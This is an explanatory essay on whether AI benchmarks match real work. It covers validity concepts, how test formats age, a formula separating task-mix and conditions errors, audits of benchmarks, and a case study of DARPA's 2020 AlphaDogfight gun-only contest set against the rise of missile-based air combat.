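# Evaluating AI on task formats practitioners have already abandoned

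## What it means for an AI test to match the work

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how well it does it, or what harm it could cause. Developers run evaluations before they release a system, customers look at the results before they buy one, and governments consult them when they decide what to regulate. Few evaluations put the system to work in an actual hospital, air force or software company. Most use a smaller task that evaluators can control and score, and people treat the result as evidence of how the system would behave on the job. The strength of that evidence depends in part on whether the task still resembles the work.

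The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets anyone compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and test portions, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of images a model gets right. This arrangement dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded years of confident promises and used shared training data and unseen test data to tell whether anyone had made progress.

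Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, are usually meant to measure something broader than reading digits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

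A task format covers what the test-taker receives, which tools and help it may use, how long it has, and how evaluators grade the result. In GSM8K, the test-taker receives a few sentences of text and returns a short answer. At the other extreme, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent, a language model that acts through software, a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations. The agent starts with a folder of standing material and works through mail, chat and a calendar. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds. A language model plays all the colleagues, and the same model grades the day against a list of things the agent must or must not do. The score also depends on whether the agent has to succeed once or every time. The best agent solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50.0% in all three. Barres and colleagues stress the stricter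 figure because an agent in actual use cannot repeat the day.

### How a score becomes a claim

*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) ends "Than Real Doctors", but the article's summary mentions "controlled simulation conditions".

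Freiesleben and Zezulka break the path from a score to a claim of this sort into steps. If M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference that someone wants to draw, the argument has the form M ∧ A → I: the measurement supports the inference only together with the assumptions. Applied to a diagnosis benchmark, the steps are these:

1. Generalization, from the cases in the test to fresh cases of the same sort. The test cases must be independent of the model, come as a random sample from one population, and be numerous enough.
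2. Extrapolation, to other tests of diagnosis. Performance must hold up across related problems, and the score must be informative about scores on other metrics.
3. Conceptualization, to diagnosis as such. The problem must capture what diagnosing involves, the cases must represent its variety, and the metric must reflect doing it well.
4. Decision, to a course of action such as letting the system advise on patients. The rule for acting on the score must serve its purpose, treat groups of people fairly and do no wider damage.

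The usual statistical safeguards, such as a large random sample, protect only the generalization step. A test format can differ from practice, meaning what practitioners do now with their current tools, colleagues and constraints. Extrapolation or conceptualization can then fail even if generalization holds, and one failed step may be enough to invalidate the claim.

Some claims hold up better than others when a test changes. ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse but their ranking stayed the same. It is therefore safer to infer that one image model beats another than to infer how good either is. This evidence doesn't show that a ranking of models against doctors would also hold, because it compares only models, all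 of which faced the same change. Giving both a doctor and a model a search engine could help one far more than the other and so change their order.

The comparison with doctors also needs a human baseline, which is how people perform on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. That is fair to both sides, but it can make the conditions for people less like those in practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the generalist physicians in the 2025 preprint on Microsoft's system worked without search. By contrast, human participants in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build software agents for a simulated business user, could use an AI coding assistant and had a soft limit of four hours per task. The AI trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks.

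The choice of human participants also matters. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that researchers often recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students or collaborators, so "human-level" means something different from one benchmark to the next. Many reports also omit the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited benchmarks for vision-language models and found 49 human baselines, only one of which had a stated time limit.

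### Construct, external and ecological validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalized the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Psychologists use external validity for the degree to which a result from one group of people under one set of conditions carries over to other people, tasks and situations. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* applies this second idea to a common problem, in which a method does well on one dataset and worse on another built for the same task.

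Ecological validity is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble the real setting to which people apply its results. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) treats it as a special case of external validity in which results have to carry over to naturally occurring situations.

Suppose an examiner gives a bookkeeper a page of long sums and no calculator. The page has good construct validity as a test of arithmetic, and some external validity if the results hold for other sums and other candidates. Its ecological validity for bookkeeping is poor, because bookkeepers now use software. If the examiner calls the result a measure of bookkeeping ability, the test loses its construct validity too. Validity in this sense depends on how someone uses a score, so a test that supports a modest claim may not support a larger one.

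Researchers classify types of validity differently. Bean and colleagues include ecological validity in what to examine when judging construct validity, while *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) treats construct validity as an external validity issue. The classification matters little as long as an evaluator checks both what ability a test measures and under what conditions.

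Evaluators often have good reason to simplify a task, because realistic tests are harder to control. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) gives the example of an experiment in a real classroom, where students change classes or drop out halfway and the experimenter can no longer be sure what caused the result. A laboratory study avoids this problem, but its results may hold for only a very narrow range of settings.

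### From rat mazes to chatbots

The demand that test conditions represent the conditions of use goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley. Experimenters in the 1930s ran rats through mazes in which the food was always on the right. Brunswik objected that cues outside the laboratory are seldom perfectly reliable, and in 1939 he published an experiment in which rats had to cope with uncertain rewards. His wider complaint, as his student Kenneth Hammond explains in *Representative Design* (1998), was that psychologists carefully sampled the people in an experiment but then generalized freely to situations they had never sampled. Hammond gives the example of research on how well people judge the character of others, in which experimenters recruited fifty to several hundred judges but too often had them all judge a single person.

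Brunswik's remedy was representative design. The researcher first defines the set of situations the conclusion should cover, then samples the experimental situations from that set, as a pollster samples respondents from a population. Without that definition, Brunswik wrote, nobody can tell whether an experiment is a normal case or "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

"Ecological validity" was also Brunswik's term, but he meant something narrower by it. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person guessing a stranger's age from cues such as hair colour, skin and posture. The ecological validity of each cue is its correlation with true age. Clothing, for instance, might have low ecological validity as a sign of age. In this usage, the term does not apply to experiments.

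The modern meaning of "ecological validity" took over in the 1970s. Ulric Neisser used the phrase in 1976 to warn that an experiment's artificial situation may differ from everyday life in ways that matter. In 1977 Urie Bronfenbrenner defined it more carefully, as the requirement that a test environment have the properties the investigator supposes it to have. An unfamiliar laboratory is therefore a good place to study how children behave in unfamiliar places, but not how they behave at home. Clinical neuropsychologists applied the term to whether their tests predicted trouble with everyday tasks such as cooking or shopping. Some built new tests around such tasks, or checked scores against observed behaviour. But a test that doesn't resemble everyday tasks, such as an abstract puzzle, may still predict difficulty with them quite well.

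De Vries and colleagues brought the idea to language AI in 2020. They argued that research on a language interface should start with a group of people who would benefit from it, and listed five common departures from this approach: synthetic language, artificial tasks, data from people who would never use the product, scripted or primed users, and single-turn conversations. One example is a large dataset of questions about pictures. The needs of blind people partly inspired the task, but sighted crowd workers wrote the questions after being told to stump a "smart robot". For *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) worked with social workers in American schools who already use chatbots. The social workers described the classroom situations they would ask about and how they would phrase their requests, and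 the researchers generated test prompts to match.

In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) find that psychologists rarely define the term "ecological validity" and often use it to attack experiments they dislike. "The real world" contains every possible situation, so nobody can sample from it or build a test to resemble it. They advise researchers to specify the context they care about. Calling an AI test unrealistic therefore settles very little. An objection is more useful if it specifies the occupation and how the test differs from it, such as a missing tool, an absent colleague or a grading rule that no employer would apply.

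### Three kinds of mismatch

Some AI tests use task formats that were once normal work but that practitioners have since abandoned. Fighter pilots used to win most of their battles with guns at close range, but now they rely mainly on missiles. A guns-only dogfight between an AI pilot and a human therefore tests an earlier form of the job.

Other formats are used to train or select people and were never the job itself. The AIME, an American mathematics examination for gifted school students, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues warn that success on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) observe in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers can usually assume adult candidates share basic abilities of perception,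 reasoning and communication, and test only for what sets them apart. An AI system may pass a selection test yet lack one of those basic abilities.

Researchers have also invented formats for evaluation. In the game GuessWhat, a player finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. De Vries and colleagues doubt that anyone would naturally use such an interface, but they still value artificial tasks as a playground for new ideas about learning and modelling. They object mainly to research that chases small gains on these tasks, because nobody knows whether a small gain will carry over to a real application. An invented format can still resemble the work. CoworkerBench uses simulated firms, but Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays as part of checking that the tasks were realistic and fair.

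Only the gun dogfight is literally an abandoned format, since the AIME and GuessWhat were never anyone's job. But anyone who cites a result from a dogfight, an exam or a game as evidence about a job is inferring that success under test conditions will carry over to practice. Sometimes that inference is sound, because the format isolates a skill the job still requires.

### Leaked answers, wrong grading and scores near the ceiling

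Benchmarks also fail in other ways that people easily confuse with an outdated format. One is leakage, also called contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. Models did significantly worse on new questions written in the same style and format as GSM8K than on the originals, and Bean and colleagues consider leakage the likely reason.

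A test can set the right task and still grade the answers badly. ImageNet's rule counts a model as correct if the official label is among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that, for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" earn full marks. For a picture of a dog sitting on a street, a model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer and a street sign can score nothing. By one estimate, about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label.

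A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. The best methods now reach about 99.87% on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, so it is of little use for comparing new models. Reading handwritten digits may still be a real task for anyone who processes paper forms.

Leaked questions, bad marking, scores at the ceiling and outdated tasks are separate faults that need separate repairs. Evaluators can write new questions, correct the marking scheme and add harder items, but none of these changes supplies the tools or information that people now have in practice. For example, a guns-only dogfight would still leave out missiles even if the starting positions were secret, the scoring was flawless and no AI had yet beaten the opponent.

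## How test formats and working practice drift apart

A test can match the work when researchers publish it and stop matching a few years later, even though nobody has changed the questions. Evaluators usually pick a format because it is easy to run and mark. As results build up, they have another reason to keep it, because it lets them compare new systems with old ones. Meanwhile, new equipment, rules and software change how people do the work.

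### Picking a format that a machine can mark

In CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, suggests asking whether a benchmark represents the work, leaves room for improvement, uses problems whose answers the model hasn't already seen, is cheap to run repeatedly, and has robust scoring. Most benchmarks fail at least one of these tests. Chandra suspects this is partly because two groups want different things. Machine-learning researchers want large tests with automatic scoring, because they rerun them to see whether a change to a model has affected the score. Teams that build coding products want tests close to what their users do, which are expensive to assemble and may need a complicated setup or human marking. A product team can accept these drawbacks because it needs only a small test and always tries the product on real users before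 launch, but they make the test useless to a model developer.

Multiple choice is the cheapest test format to run. El Filali and Bedar (2026) explain in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a program can score a model without having it write anything, by reading off the probability the model assigns to "A", "B" and the other options. This takes little computing and gives the same result every time. Marking by experts is better, but it is too slow and expensive to repeat with every new version of a model. However, multiple choice is an odd task to give a model. Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark, warns against testing models on things people never do, and El Filali and Bedar give the example of a patient who tells a doctor about a sore elbow and asks for a choice among lettered options.

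Convenience also shapes where the questions come from. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 42.6% took at least some of their material from earlier benchmarks. A new benchmark may therefore use a much older format.

### Why a format stays in use

A test's results become more useful as more systems take it, because each new system can be compared with the earlier ones. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a few widely shared benchmarks make systems easier to compare, but researchers then work on whatever those benchmarks reward. Anyone who switches to a new format has to rerun the older systems or give up the comparison.

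The habit of using a particular benchmark then becomes an obligation. *SE Journals in 2036* (2026), an essay on software engineering research written as if from the future, describes how colleagues first doubt that anyone will find the data for a benchmark, then concede that it sometimes helps, and later insist that "You must compare to this baseline". In the last stage, the results become repetitive. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers of about 110 publications on the failings of benchmarks, reports similar complaints. Researchers have to show results on the dominant benchmarks even where a more specific one would suit the task better, and new benchmarks struggle to compete with well-cited ones. Companies also have an incentive to keep using familiar tests, because a high score on one helps to sell a product.

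People who could build better benchmarks often gain little from doing so. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) points out that academics earn credit when their benchmarks are cited and used. In the short term, a hastily made benchmark can be cited and used as much as a careful one, which takes far more work to build.

Even a modest revision to a benchmark creates work that keeping the old format avoids. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that the old and new versions of a repaired or refreshed benchmark need an explicit link before anyone can draw a trend through both. One way to make that link is to run the same models on each version.

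Some reasons for keeping an old test are good. A developer who has just changed a model's training data wants to know whether anything broke. If the model drops 20 points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, something probably did. El Filali and Bedar note that the absolute score hardly matters for this purpose. It also doesn't matter whether the questions resemble the work people do.

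Developers also drop tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. Several leading models had passed 90 on MMLU, so it could no longer distinguish between them, but developers may also omit scores to save money or make a model look better.

A benchmark for an abandoned task can avoid being classed as saturated if its scores still separate the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, most chosen because developers or researchers use them widely, and found nearly half saturated. It judged saturation only by how close together the top five models scored relative to the statistical noise.

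A test that replaces a saturated one may also keep the same format. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) describes a cycle in which models master a benchmark and researchers replace it with a harder one. Several developers have moved from MMLU to GPQA Diamond, a set of harder science questions. Miller and Tang (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* that both tests use multiple choice.

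### How the work moves on

Equipment is the most visible cause of change, as when missiles displaced guns in air combat. Rules can also change a job. If a new law requires caseworkers to record the reasons for every decision, a test that marks only the decision no longer covers the whole job. New tools can automate a skill, as accounting software did with long addition.

AI can itself be the new tool, so a test can become outdated partly because AI systems got good at it. For example, if an AI assistant takes over most of the writing of short functions, programmers spend more of their day deciding what to build and checking what the assistant wrote. A test that asks programmers to write short functions may still measure that skill accurately, but the skill now makes up a smaller part of their work. Old scores from programmers who worked alone also become a poor guide to what a programmer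 can do today.

Changes in working practice are hard to date, but *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured a simpler kind of ageing, in which the official answers to factual questions go out of date. For example, a benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the world's most populous country, although India now is. The researchers took the questions with changeable answers from five popular factual benchmarks and compared the official answers with current ones found on the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of those official answers were out of date, depending on the benchmark. Some of the mismatches are probably search errors, since a manual check found the lookups to be about 90% accurate. The oldest benchmark, from 2017, had 37% outdated answers, while one from 2019 had 64%, so age alone does not explain the differences.

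GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark, because its up-to-date answer disagreed with the official one. Researchers kept using the tests anyway, and two of the five benchmarks were each cited more than 1,000 times in 2024.

An outdated fact in a test is comparatively easy to catch, because anyone can look up the right answer. But looking up answers won't reveal that people no longer do the task, or now do it with a tool the test forbids, because the official answers can all still be correct.

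### Splitting the gap in two

The difference between a test score and success at work has two sources, and a little arithmetic separates them. Divide the job into types of task. For each type, let v be its share of the test and w its share of the work. Let p be the system's success rate under test conditions and q its success rate under working conditions. The test score is Σvp, the average of p weighted by the test's shares, and real success is Σwq. Then

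test score − real success = Σ(v − w)p + Σw(p − q)

This comes from adding and subtracting Σwp, the score the system would get on a test with the right mix of tasks but the old conditions. The first term is the task-mix error, which comes from testing tasks in the wrong proportions. The second is the conditions error, which comes from testing the right tasks with unrealistic information, tools, opposition or grading. A positive total means the test overstates the system's performance.

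In a hypothetical test made up of equal parts A and B, a system that succeeds at 90% of A and 80% of B scores 0.85. The job now includes a third kind of task, C, which the test leaves out.

| Task | Share of test (v) | Share of work (w) | Success on test (p) | Success at work (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0% | 50% | untested | unknown |

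Even if the system does exactly as well on A and B as it did in the test, they contribute only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42 to real success. C adds between 0 and 0.5, so real success lies between 0.42 and 0.92. The test overstates real success if the system succeeds at less than 86% of C and understates it if the system succeeds at more. An evaluator can't tell which is true from the score of 0.85, or from knowing that the test is outdated.

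The two errors can also cancel, so a test score may match real performance by luck, and correcting only one error can make the score less accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system's success rate on C would be 0.6 under test conditions, but that better tools at work raise its rates to 0.95 on A, 0.9 on B and 0.8 on C. Its real success rate is then 0.86, almost exactly the test score, because a task-mix error of +0.13 offsets a conditions error of −0.14. Correcting only the task mix would change the score to 0.72, which is further from the real rate than the original score.

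The formula assumes that each task succeeds or fails by itself. But many jobs are sequences of tasks in which one failure spoils the result. If every case needed A and then B, and failures at the two were independent, a system that scored 0.9 on A and 0.8 on B would finish only 72% of cases.

Researchers have begun to measure v and w for real benchmarks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) took 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and the work they involve. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but account for 7.6% of US employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, supplied 1.4% of the examples, and legal work, which is 70% digital, supplied 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute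 the imbalance to benchmark builders favouring tasks that are easy to state and verify. The imbalance causes a task-mix error when someone reads the combined results as evidence about office work in general, but not when someone uses a programming benchmark to judge programming.

### What three audits of benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues conducted the largest hand-checked audit. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions, including whether a person would use a model the way the task assumes.

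Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Partly real tasks, such as real shopping requests carried out on a mock website, appeared in 32.3%, and representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. A benchmark can fall into several groups. These labels involve judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all questions averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish outside the conferences, including many in product announcements.

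Miller and Tang compared what people use chatbots for with what benchmarks test. They grouped tasks from a survey of Danish workers into six things people want from a chatbot. They then took a dataset of more than four million prompts to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, already sorted by occupational task, and assigned the 100 most common tasks to the same six groups by hand. Those 100 tasks made up about half of all prompts. Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of this usage and reviewing work to 58.9%, compared with 25.5% for writing new text. They found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work, either among the benchmarks that seven leading developers reported for their models or in a wider search.

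The 58.9% share for reviewing somewhat overstates how much work goes untested, because it includes bug fixing, which several benchmarks do test. Miller and Tang let a task belong to several groups, and they counted "modify existing software to correct errors" as both technical assistance and reviewing. The shares also describe what people ask one chatbot to do, not how they spend their working day. Still, Chandra noticed the same gap from inside the software industry and reports that none of the benchmarks researchers have proposed for code review has become widely used.

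In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used the public administration literature to work out what a government office would need to know before adopting an AI agent. They concluded that a benchmark should test connected steps of a process, use realistic tasks, cover work specific to the public sector, and report both cost and fairness. To be realistic, a benchmark also needs the right mix of tasks. Deciding cases takes up only a small part of a public servant's time, and studies of failed government algorithms often blame designers who concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

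No benchmark in more than 1,300 papers met all the requirements. Only eight tested a connected process specific to the public sector, and 77.6% of the papers reported neither cost nor fairness. A language model labelled the papers, and the researchers checked its labels against 54 papers they had labelled themselves. Agreement was good on public-sector relevance, cost and fairness but poor on whether a benchmark tests a process, which the model marked as true about three times as often as the researchers did. This doesn't change the main result, because only one paper reported both cost and fairness, so hardly any could have qualified even if the other requirements were judged generously.

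The zero out of 1,300 is less damning than it sounds, because most of these benchmarks were never meant for government offices, and even one with a thoroughly realistic task fails if its makers leave out the cost. Rystrøm and colleagues themselves accept that general benchmarks can measure abilities a public office needs. They attribute the mismatch to "paths of least resistance", the conventions of computer science and the availability of data.

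All three audits examine what is in the tests. They provide a good deal of information about v in the formula, and some about w and about whether test conditions resemble working conditions. None measures q, the success rate at work, so they can't show how large the gap is or whether the tests make AI look better or worse than it is.

To find out whether a benchmark reflects real work, researchers have to compare its results with results from a more realistic setting. For example, they could compare a model's exam score with its results in a trial where it supports doctors. Bean and colleagues looked for such comparisons and found them in only 23 benchmarks, about one in twenty. Reviewers judged another 119 to be realistic already, but that is an opinion about the task and can't replace the comparison.

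*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites more than twenty cases in which good test scores did not carry over to practice. In one, a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in use. These examples show that a large gap can occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often a good score is followed by a bad result, because Mondal and Bhardwaj collected them to illustrate failure. They also leave out any system that did better in use than on its test.

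## Air combat: testing gun dogfights in an age of long-range missiles

Air combat is a rare case in which changes in practice are easy to date, because historians list the victories fighter pilots have claimed since the 1960s and the weapon used in each. By the end of the 1980s, pilots had almost stopped winning with guns. In 2020, DARPA still chose a simulated gun battle to test an AI against a fighter pilot, and the AI won every round.

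### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A dogfight is a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. DARPA wanted to know whether an AI could learn to fight one, and whether a competition would attract companies other than traditional defence contractors. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe how their employer, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, ran the contest. DARPA chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. The laboratory supplied a simulator built on open-source flight software, and each team supplied only an agent to fly the aircraft.

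The simulator ran much faster than real time. This suited reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The laboratory used it to train a practice opponent against earlier copies of itself. Simpler opponents followed scripts, and the simplest, nicknamed Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. The teams' agents fought the laboratory's in November 2019 and January 2020, and each other in May 2020.

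The finals streamed live on YouTube on 18–20 August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in the semifinal and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. Its agent then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew the simulator in a virtual-reality headset. Banger was a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

The two fought five times, starting from neutral positions at different altitudes. Under the rules Hunt describes in *Welcome to the future of air combat*, the aircraft approached head-on, and the first to point its nose at the other from within 3,000 feet, roughly gun range, won. Neither side had missiles, radar or a wingman, and neither had to account for fuel, other threats or rules of engagement. Heron's agent won all five fights, most of them within the first passes. In the fifth, Banger survived those passes by manoeuvring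 hard out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. In TWZ's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun shots by the agent and none by Banger.

DeMay and colleagues conclude that the programme showed AI agents "could surpass the performance of human experts". Five wins over one expert are weak evidence for this, even within the simulator. An agent with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about one time in twenty. The score of 15 shots to none makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how other pilots would have done.

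### What helped the AI win

The agent always had exact information about its opponent's position and motion, which no fighter pilot has. Hunt quotes an old saying among pilots, "lose sight, lose the fight". A radar in the nose covers only a cone in front of the aircraft, and in a turning fight pilots must twist around to keep the enemy in view.

To make this fairer, the laboratory designed Banger's display to match the information the agent received, with readings for the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed. But Banger had to read the display while flying, whereas the agent received the values directly as data. Neither would have had this information in a real cockpit, so giving it to both also made the contest less realistic. DeMay and colleagues themselves list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

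Heron's agent used that information to make gun attacks from the front. Two fighters flying toward each other approach so fast that the Navy commander estimates a pilot has about three seconds to line up the gun, fire and avoid a collision. The agent repeatedly made this shot, which the commander considers a low-probability one for a human.

Human pilots also have little chance to practise the shot, because training rules forbid it on the grounds that two aircraft pointing at each other could collide. The U.S. Air Force's manual of training-flight rules, *AFMAN11-214* (2022), requires attackers to break off any gun attack "exceeding 135 degrees aspect inside 9,000 feet", except in some exercises against helicopters. Aspect is the attacker's position measured from the target's tail, so 0 degrees is directly behind and 180 degrees is head-on. The rule bans shots from within 45 degrees of the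 target's nose, out to three times the range at which guns scored in the contest. This edition appeared two years after the contest, but the Navy commander described a similar Navy ban just after the finals.

These bans apply only to training, and pilots are allowed to take head-on shots like the agent's in war. But Banger fought much as F-16 pilots train to fight, and that training leaves out such attacks. Some of the 5–0 margin may therefore reflect unfamiliarity, and a pilot who had practised against the agent for a month might have lasted longer. Banger did better in the fifth fight, which is consistent with this, though one fight is weak evidence.

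Other conditions favoured the human. The last fight included a long turn at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. In an aircraft, Banger would have had to tense the legs and abdomen and control every breath to stay conscious, but none of this was necessary in a chair with a headset. The Navy commander expects freedom from these limits to be a lasting advantage for AI pilots, and a simulator hides it. Even so, Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that Bell, answering questions for Heron about the agent's accurate aim, pointed out that the set-up had put the human pilot at a disadvantage.

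### How missiles replaced guns

These errors all concern the conditions of a gun fight, but how often pilots still fight with guns also matters. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American defence think tank, compiled 1,467 claimed victories over fixed-wing combat aircraft between 1965 and 2013. Pilots scored 520 of them with guns, and 490 of those came before November 1973, just after the Yom Kippur War.

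| Period | Claimed victories | With guns | Gun share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 to October 1973 | 969 | 490 | 51% |
| November 1973 to 2013 | 498 | 30 | 6% |

Missiles account for 440 of the 498 later claims. In most of 28 others, the losing pilot flew into the ground. A combat jet last shot down another with a gun in May 1988, when an Iranian F-4 destroyed an Iraqi Su-22.

Pilots often overstate how many aircraft they shot down, usually in good faith. Between December 1950 and July 1951, American pilots in Korea claimed to have shot down 45 Soviet-flown MiGs, but Russian records later showed 19 losses. Stillion thinks the true number of aircraft shot down since 1965 is probably less than half the number claimed. These errors affect the totals more than each weapon's share. Pilots would have had to exaggerate gun and missile kills at very different rates to produce a fall from 51% to 6%.

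Missiles took a long time to become dominant, and early tests of them were misleading too. Before the Vietnam War, trials led the US military to expect success rates of 71% for its radar-guided Sparrow missile and 65% for the heat-seeking Sidewinder. In the bombing campaign of 1965–1968, the actual rates were about 8% and 15%. Stillion traces many of the pilots' difficulties to the designers' assumption that the targets would be Soviet bombers flying high and straight. Over Vietnam the targets were agile fighters at lower altitudes, often mixed with friendly aircraft, and pilots usually had to get close enough to identify them by eye. By the 1991 Gulf War, electronics had improved, and Air Force crews hit with 51% of their Sparrows and 67% of their Sidewinders.

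Better radar also changed how aircraft fought. In the Gulf War, American radar aircraft behind the front identified the enemy first in 27 of 33 engagements with fixed-wing aircraft. On average, the Iraqis were then still more than 70 nautical miles (130 km) from the American fighters. In 16 of the 33 engagements, the pilots fired from beyond visual range. Turning fights like those AlphaDogfight simulated were rare. Stillion reports significant manoeuvring for position in only four engagements, although the accompanying percentages fit five better.

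The Gulf War was also very one-sided. On its first day, the coalition flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraqi airspace, while Iraq flew about a hundred fighter sorties. An air force without radar aircraft overhead might get into close fights more often. Stillion's larger database covers wars between more evenly matched opponents, but it counts only victories, so it leaves out dogfights that ended without a shootdown.

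There have been few air battles since 2013 to add to the count, but two recent conflicts give no sign of a return to guns. By most public accounts, India and Pakistan fought mainly with long-range missiles in May 2025, although the two governments disagree about each other's losses. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) cites the war in Ukraine as further evidence that combat beyond visual range matters most.

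For close-range fights, fighters now carry missiles that a pilot can aim by looking at the target, even if it is behind the aircraft. Stillion expects such fights to end with both sides shooting each other down, which gives capable air forces a strong reason to avoid them. A guns-only contest therefore differs from both modern dogfights and long-range combat.

In the gap formula, this is a large task-mix error. Suppose guns decide 6% of real fights, as they did among the claims after 1973, and the agent also wins every gun fight under real conditions. If nobody has tested it in the other 94%, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, and the 5–0 score barely narrows that range.

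### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

Pilots haven't given up dogfighting. The Navy commander calls the argument about its death "a tired one" and says Navy pilots train for it constantly, under the name "basic fighter manoeuvres". The training teaches them to judge an aircraft's speed and height against an opponent's while working the weapons under physical strain. Missiles can also miss, and pilots need to know what to do next. Hunt adds that practice makes flying instinctive, so pilots can concentrate on the harder problems of a modern battle.

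The commander also makes a stronger claim, that they have never met a pilot who was above average in dogfights but struggled in other missions. If that is generally true, dogfighting is a good test of human pilots even though they seldom do it in war. But those pilots have all passed the same selection and learned to use radar, work with wingmen and follow rules of engagement. Heron's agent needed none of this for a simulated dogfight. Hunt argues that the agent's style would be dangerous in a larger battle because it took every possible shot and considered only the next five to ten seconds. A dogfighting record may therefore predict a human pilot's success in other missions without predicting an agent's.

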